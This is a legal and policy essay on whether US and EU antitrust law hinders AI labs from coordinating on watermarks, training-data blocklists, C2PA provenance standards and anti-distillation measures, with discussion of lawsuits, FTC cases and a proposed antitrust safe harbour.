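A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone. In 1941 the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by dress designers who refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs, even though the designers argued that the copying itself was wrongful. Since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), courts have mostly treated boycotts as illegal per se only when the boycotters have market power or control something their rivals need. A boycott meant to raise the boycotters' own pay is still illegal per se, as the Supreme Court held in 1990 in a case against a group of Washington defence lawyers.

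Courts usually judge technical standards under the rule of reason, because customers benefit when products work together. Companies risk liability when they take control of the standard-setting process or use the standard to keep competitors out. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel conduit had paid people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a heater maker complained that gas companies wouldn't supply gas for heaters that their association hadn't approved. A 2004 law protects standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part. It guarantees the bodies rule-of-reason treatment and spares them triple damages if they notify the government.

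In December 2024, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for federal antitrust enforcement, withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less official guidance. The guidelines had offered a safety zone to collaborations with no more than 20% of the market. This wouldn't have covered an agreement among all the leading labs, but the guidelines also explained how officials analysed larger collaborations. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that the agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement. In November 2026, antitrust experts were still asking for guidance.

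### Article 101 and the EU guidelines

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements whose object is to restrict competition, such as price fixing, or that have that effect. Its third paragraph exempts an agreement that promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves real competition in the market. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify.

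Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, setting a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and outsiders can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

The guidelines also have a chapter on sustainability agreements, which accepts that a company acting alone may lose out to rivals that free-ride on its efforts. This is the problem in the four-lab game, although the chapter was written with physical pollution and labour conditions in mind, not training data. The guidelines offer a soft safe harbour to sustainability standards that are open and voluntary, let members do more than the minimum, and limit exchanges of sensitive information to what is necessary. To qualify, a standard must also leave prices and quality largely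 unaffected or cover no more than 20% of the market.

It is essential that labs agreeing on a minimum standard remain free to exceed it. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The US government had sued carmakers over a similar agreement on smog controls in 1969. Labs that set a common minimum for detecting marked text would have a good defence, but if they also promised one another not to exceed it, their agreement would resemble the carmakers' agreements.

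### One watermark for every lab

If all labs adopted a single watermark, such as Google's SynthID, they would likely be accused of shutting out other watermarks and no longer competing to build better ones. The watermark's owner could raise its fees or refuse to serve a rival. If rivals had to send it their output for marking, it might also learn how much their customers generate or see their products before launch.

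The defence is fairly strong, since anyone checking a file would need one test instead of ten and would get fewer false positives. To lower the antitrust risk, the labs could choose the watermark based on published performance tests and secure a licence that the owner can't withdraw at will. Each lab should stay free to add other watermarks or switch to a different one. An independent operator could run the encoder and detector, so that no lab receives its rivals' images or launch dates.

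SynthID's current partners seem to keep much of their freedom to use other systems. OpenAI uses its own text watermark and also signs its images with C2PA records. An exclusive agreement would be harder to defend, because labs can make detection compatible while keeping their own watermarks, and a court could treat that as a less restrictive way to get the same benefit.

### One list of excluded sites

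A shared blocklist could expose labs to a claim of group boycott. A site would have difficulty making this claim if labs only left it out of training, because crawlers don't pay for the pages they copy and so the owner loses no sale. The claim would be stronger if labs stopped buying licences from listed publishers, or if their chatbots stopped linking to those publishers' sites.

The advertising industry has already tried a similar arrangement. The World Federation of Advertisers set up the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) to help brands keep their advertisements away from harmful content. In August 2024 Elon Musk's X sued over what it called an illegal boycott of its social network. Webster (2024) reported in *The ‘ad cartel’ Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* that GARM halted its work two days later because it couldn't afford to fight the suit.

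On March 26, 2026, Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit because X had failed to show any harm that federal antitrust law covers, according to Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026). She wrote that X hadn't alleged that the boycott would let a rival social network corner the supply of advertising space, according to an extract from her order in LegalReader's *Federal Court Dismisses Twitter Lawsuit Against Jaded Advertisers* (2026). On that reasoning, a publisher on a training blocklist would also lose unless the labs were helping one of its competitors.

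X appealed, and Boyle's reasoning may not survive. The American Antitrust Institute, which supports neither side, told the appeals court that Boyle had merged the question of whether the boycott harmed competition with the separate question of whether X's losses came from that alleged harm. The institute thinks X has said enough on the second question by alleging that a powerful group of buyers refused to buy from it. Yun (2026), in *Brief for Amicus Curiae, Professor John Yun in Support of Appellant*, goes further in X's favour, arguing that when members of a trade association bargain jointly with a trading partner, the harm falls directly on that partner.

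The World Federation of Advertisers has since settled with X and agreed not to restart GARM or "a similar initiative", according to MediaPost's *WFA, X Settle GARM Suit*. The claims against ten advertisers remain, and the Justice Department took X's side in August, according to MediaPost's *DOJ Backs Musk Push To Revive Case Against Advertisers* (2026). Mars, CVS, Nestlé and other brands want the appeals court to uphold the dismissal (Law360, *Brands Urge 5th Circ. Not To Revive X's Ad Boycott Suit*), and the latest reports don't mention a ruling.

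Labs should probably worry more about the FTC. PPC Land reported that on April 15, 2026, the FTC and eight states sued the advertising agencies WPP, Publicis and Dentsu. The FTC alleges that these three and their main rivals agreed on a common "Brand Safety Floor" instead of competing to offer advertisers different brand-safety tools. Sites with supposed misinformation fell below the floor and risked losing all advertising from the agencies' clients. The complaint also alleges that firms like NewsGuard used the misinformation label to cut off income to sites with disfavoured political views.

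WPP, Publicis and Dentsu settled with the FTC without admitting or denying wrongdoing. Campaign Asia's *FTC settles alleged boycott and ‘unlawful collusion’ between WPP, Publicis and Dentsu* says the order covers the use of exclusion lists. Havas settled later, and an earlier order covers Omnicom and IPG, so FTC orders now bind all of the "Big Six" agencies. No judge has ruled on whether the FTC's theory is right, because every case ended in a settlement.

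The theory would closely fit a shared training blocklist. Labs compete partly on how well they filter data, and a common list with a common threshold would replace some of that competition. The labs could answer that the list gives them cleaner data at lower cost and therefore better models, a type of benefit that counts under the rule of reason. They could also argue that their case differs from the agencies' because a training filter doesn't cut off a publisher's income.

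The safest list would come from an independent body that measures how much of a site's text is AI-generated, regardless of whether the text is true or what politics it supports. The body would publish its criteria and hear appeals. Each lab would then decide whether to use the list and at what threshold, much as members of the terrorist-content database GIFCT decide individually how to handle matches. Each lab could also separately buy NewsGuard's list. But if NewsGuard relayed promises among the labs to exclude the same sites, a court could infer an agreement among them even if they had never met.

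### An open provenance standard

C2PA is the least risky of these arrangements because it is open to everyone and doesn't oblige companies to attach records. It also lets one tool read files from different companies, a well-known benefit of standards.

An antitrust claim would most likely concern certification. A camera maker that can't get onto the trust list can't produce records that checkers will trust. This does little harm while most pictures have no record. But if the large platforms on C2PA's steering committee agreed to hide pictures without a trusted record, the excluded maker would be in much the same position as the heater company in *Radiant Burners*. Published tests that apply equally to members and outsiders reduce this risk, as does an independent appeal for products that fail. Platforms should decide separately how to treat unsigned files. Attendees at C2PA meetings also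 need to avoid discussing prices and launch plans.

### An agreement not to ship unmarked output

None of these agreements would stop a lab from selling unmarked text. Solving the four-lab game would require every lab to promise to mark everything, and that agreement carries the most legal risk. It works by removing the unmarked alternative that customers could switch to, which a plaintiff would call an agreement to limit output. The labs would reply that they had set a quality standard and that cleaner training data improves their models.

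Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the result could depend on whose benefits it counted. Suppose that marking one more percentage point of AI text harms customers who wanted it unmarked by 2 units. It also benefits the labs' customers by 1 unit, through better models, and readers by 3 units, half of which go to people who are also customers of the labs.

| Whose gains and losses count | Gains | Losses | Net |
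|---|---|---|---|
| Customers and all readers | 4 | 2 | +2 |
| Customers, only as users of the models | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Customers, including what they gain as readers | 2.5 | 2 | +0.5 |

*Made-up figures, per percentage point of text marked.*

US courts would tend towards the second row, because they have traditionally refused to let benefits to outsiders offset harm to a market's customers, although the Supreme Court hasn't settled the question for agreements of this kind. The EU guidelines are closer to the third row, because they allow benefits to a wider group to count if that group substantially overlaps with the customers who are harmed. The agreement is therefore more likely to be allowed in the EU, but the AI Act makes it largely unnecessary there.

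A lawsuit filed on September 18, 2026, suggests how a plaintiff would attack an agreement on marking, although it concerns the pace of AI development. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, four paying AI subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, of agreeing to improve their products more slowly. They want to represent all paying US subscribers to the four services. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) traces the claim to September 12, when Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei published an essay calling for coordination on the pace of development, and leaders of the other three companies responded favourably in public.

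The complaint cites no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

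The case is at an early stage, and public enthusiasm for an idea isn't necessarily an agreement. But the head of a lab who published an essay proposing that every lab mark its text worldwide would give lawyers the same kind of material. Damages would be harder to prove than in *Buist*, because plaintiffs would have to show how much less a chatbot subscription is worth when its text carries an invisible mark.

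Labs have safer ways to reach the same result. They can jointly ask Congress to require marking, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. Even the *Buist* plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* that states can also let AI companies coordinate on safety without breaking federal antitrust law. Under Supreme Court precedent, a state has to adopt a clear policy of replacing competition and actively supervise what the companies do, so a law that only gave labs permission wouldn't be enough.

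### The dispute over a safe harbour

The best evidence that antitrust law discourages useful cooperation comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a rival model's answers to copy its abilities. US labs accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale. Each lab sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so the labs would catch more of them by sharing data such as the accounts' network addresses and usage patterns.

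Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. They "have not had a conversation about how to counter it", he said. The labs share a strong interest in countering distillation and would not obviously lose customers by doing so, so antitrust law is a more convincing explanation for their inaction on distillation than on marking. But Meserole speaks for companies that would benefit from an antitrust exemption.

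Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, to remove this obstacle, with a companion bill in the House. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about six kinds of AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first notified the Justice Department. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to reduce one of these risks. The information-sharing part doesn't permit boycotts or exchanges of price information.

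The six risks include stolen models, weapons and loss of control over AI, but not unmarked text or a polluted web. A marking agreement meant to clean up training data would also fail the exclusive-purpose test, because better training data is a commercial benefit.

One of the six categories might cover a small part of the problem. It concerns models that are vulnerable to "unauthorized access" on behalf of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, which the bill defines to include manipulated data and compromised training datasets. Labs could argue that this category lets them warn one another about the pro-Kremlin Pravda network. The argument is weak because publishing pages for crawlers to find isn't access in any ordinary sense. Agreeing to exclude the sites could also still count as a boycott.

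The bill's prospects are unclear. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, before further negotiations. According to the *Buist* complaint, Congress had enacted no exemption by September 18. Experts were still debating in November whether it should.

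Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey published on November 17, think that existing law is enough. Many would welcome guidance from the agencies, or a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a plan. One warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, while another suggested that a standards body could address safety concerns under existing law. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller also thinks that labs have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests, and he points to several existing options that offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

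Supporters of a safe harbour reply that agency guidance doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state governments from suing. They cite cybersecurity as a precedent. In April 2014 the agencies announced that antitrust law shouldn't block companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained nervous until Congress passed an exemption in December 2015. The argument is reasonable, and private plaintiffs did bring the *Buist* suit. The supporters writing in Just Security disclose that they developed an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors.

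They also object that business review letters take months, which is too slow when a lab has just discovered a dangerous flaw. A delay of a few months matters little for marking, because pollution builds up over years and the EU code gave labs until February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Asking the Justice Department for a letter would be a sensible first step toward a common watermark or blocklist.

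Other critics think the exemption would mainly protect the largest labs from competition. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360 also reported the administration's view in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. But the administration has promised to help companies coordinate against distillation, so its scepticism seems to depend on what they want to coordinate on. It would probably like a shared list of websites least, given the cases against the advertising agencies.

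The critics have a good point about marking. Established labs could agree on a watermark that is expensive to run or that open-weight models can't enforce, then press customers to reject anything without it. An exemption for such an agreement would remove a newcomer's main legal protection, so it would need to require the same open access and objective criteria that make an agreement easier to defend without an exemption.

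### Clean data as an advantage for established labs

Competition law may also matter when labs don't cooperate, because companies with clean data from before 2022 have an advantage over newcomers. Burden and colleagues compare such data to steel made before the first nuclear explosions, which manufacturers of sensitive instruments still seek out because it is less radioactive. They add that established labs also get new human feedback from millions of users who rate chatbot answers. Newcomers need a good product to attract that many users, but they need those users' ratings to build one.

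The advantage is smaller for public web text than this comparison implies, because Common Crawl's releases from before 2022 are free to download. Newcomers still can't download private messages and documents, or deleted pages that Common Crawl never copied. Old text also becomes less useful for questions about recent events.

European competition law offers several ways to challenge such an advantage. If a lab paid a publisher to license an archive to nobody else, the contract might violate Article 101. Authorities could make access to data a condition of approving a merger. A newcomer could also claim under Article 102 that a dominant company was abusing its position by refusing access. Burden and colleagues consider this very difficult, because the newcomer has to prove dominance and harm to competition, and the owner can plead copyright, trade secrets or privacy. European courts also generally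 ask whether the newcomer could compete without the data, and the existence of Common Crawl would make it easier to argue that the newcomer could.

If a newcomer won a lawsuit for access to data, the court would still have to find a workable remedy. It could grant the newcomer a copy of the data, limited access through an API, or only the right to train a model where the data are stored. Germany adopted a rule on access to data in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it hasn't yet proved effective. Young AI companies also depend on venture capital and can't spend years suing a large technology company.

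US law is less helpful, because even a monopolist usually has no duty to share with its rivals. But courts can order sharing after finding other violations. In September 2025, for example, a judge who had ruled that Google illegally maintained a search monopoly ordered it to give qualified competitors some of its search data, but declined to break the company up.

Burden and colleagues would therefore go beyond competition law and require owners of large clean datasets to share them with anyone who can show they need them. An international organisation could hold the data and charge for each use in training. Commercial users would pay a fair price, and non-commercial researchers might pay nothing. Part of the money would go to the main contributors. Burden and colleagues model this on licences for patents that a technical standard requires, and on treaties that share the profits from plant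 genetic resources.

This could work for books, news archives and old web pages. Private messages are a much harder case. The people who wrote them never agreed to let even one company train on them, and making the AI market fairer is a weak reason to share them with several more. Training models where the messages are stored would reduce the exposure, but the people who wrote them still wouldn't have agreed to it.

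Marking could help newcomers catch up by letting them collect clean new text, but only if they have access to the detectors. Suppose a newcomer with almost no output of its own joins the four-lab game. With no marking, it bears a harm of 100, like everyone else. If the four labs mark all their text but share detectors only among themselves, their harm falls to zero while their new competitor's stays at 100.

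Antitrust law is well suited to preventing labs from shutting newcomers out of a shared detector pool. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court struck down rules that let newspapers keep their local competitors out of a shared news service. Labs that excluded newcomers would face a similar challenge, so legal pressure could make their agreement better for the rest of the market.

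### How much antitrust law explains

Antitrust law can't explain why a lab fails to do something it could do alone. OpenAI needed no rival's consent to release its first text watermark, and reportedly held it back because it could lose customers and because the watermark was easy to remove and might harm users. OpenAI also decided on its own to turn on its new watermark by default only in the EU. Labs can filter out canary strings or publish a detector without any agreement, too.

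Rival labs have written the C2PA standard together for years, and several use Google's image watermark, all without a special antitrust exemption. If legal risk were the main obstacle to sharing text detectors, some lab would probably have asked the Justice Department for a business review letter on the subject, but none has announced such a request.

Antitrust law probably matters more for blocklists, especially since the FTC's cases. GARM closed within days of being sued, long before X lost in court, so an organiser has to consider the cost of a lawsuit as well as the chance of losing it. The law matters most for a promise by all labs to mark all their output, which is the only agreement that would directly stop customers from moving to a rival whose output is unmarked.

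Even a small risk can prevent that agreement. Suppose four labs each have 20 million US subscribers paying $240 a year, and a court decides that marking made a year's subscription worth 1% less. The damages would be $192 million, tripled to $576 million, and any one lab could have to pay the full amount. With a 10% chance of losing, the expected cost to a lab could be as high as $58 million, before legal fees. A lab would accept that cost if cleaner data were worth more to it, but the collapse experiments suggest that the damage to large labs is still small and that they can avoid part of it by filtering their own data.

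Labs have so little to gain from an agreement that the legal risk alone could stop them, but so could the cost of checking on one another or the fear that one of them will cheat. A safe harbour would remove only the legal risk. Labs would still want to hold on to their customers and keep their best filters to themselves, so rivalry probably does more than antitrust law to prevent coordination.
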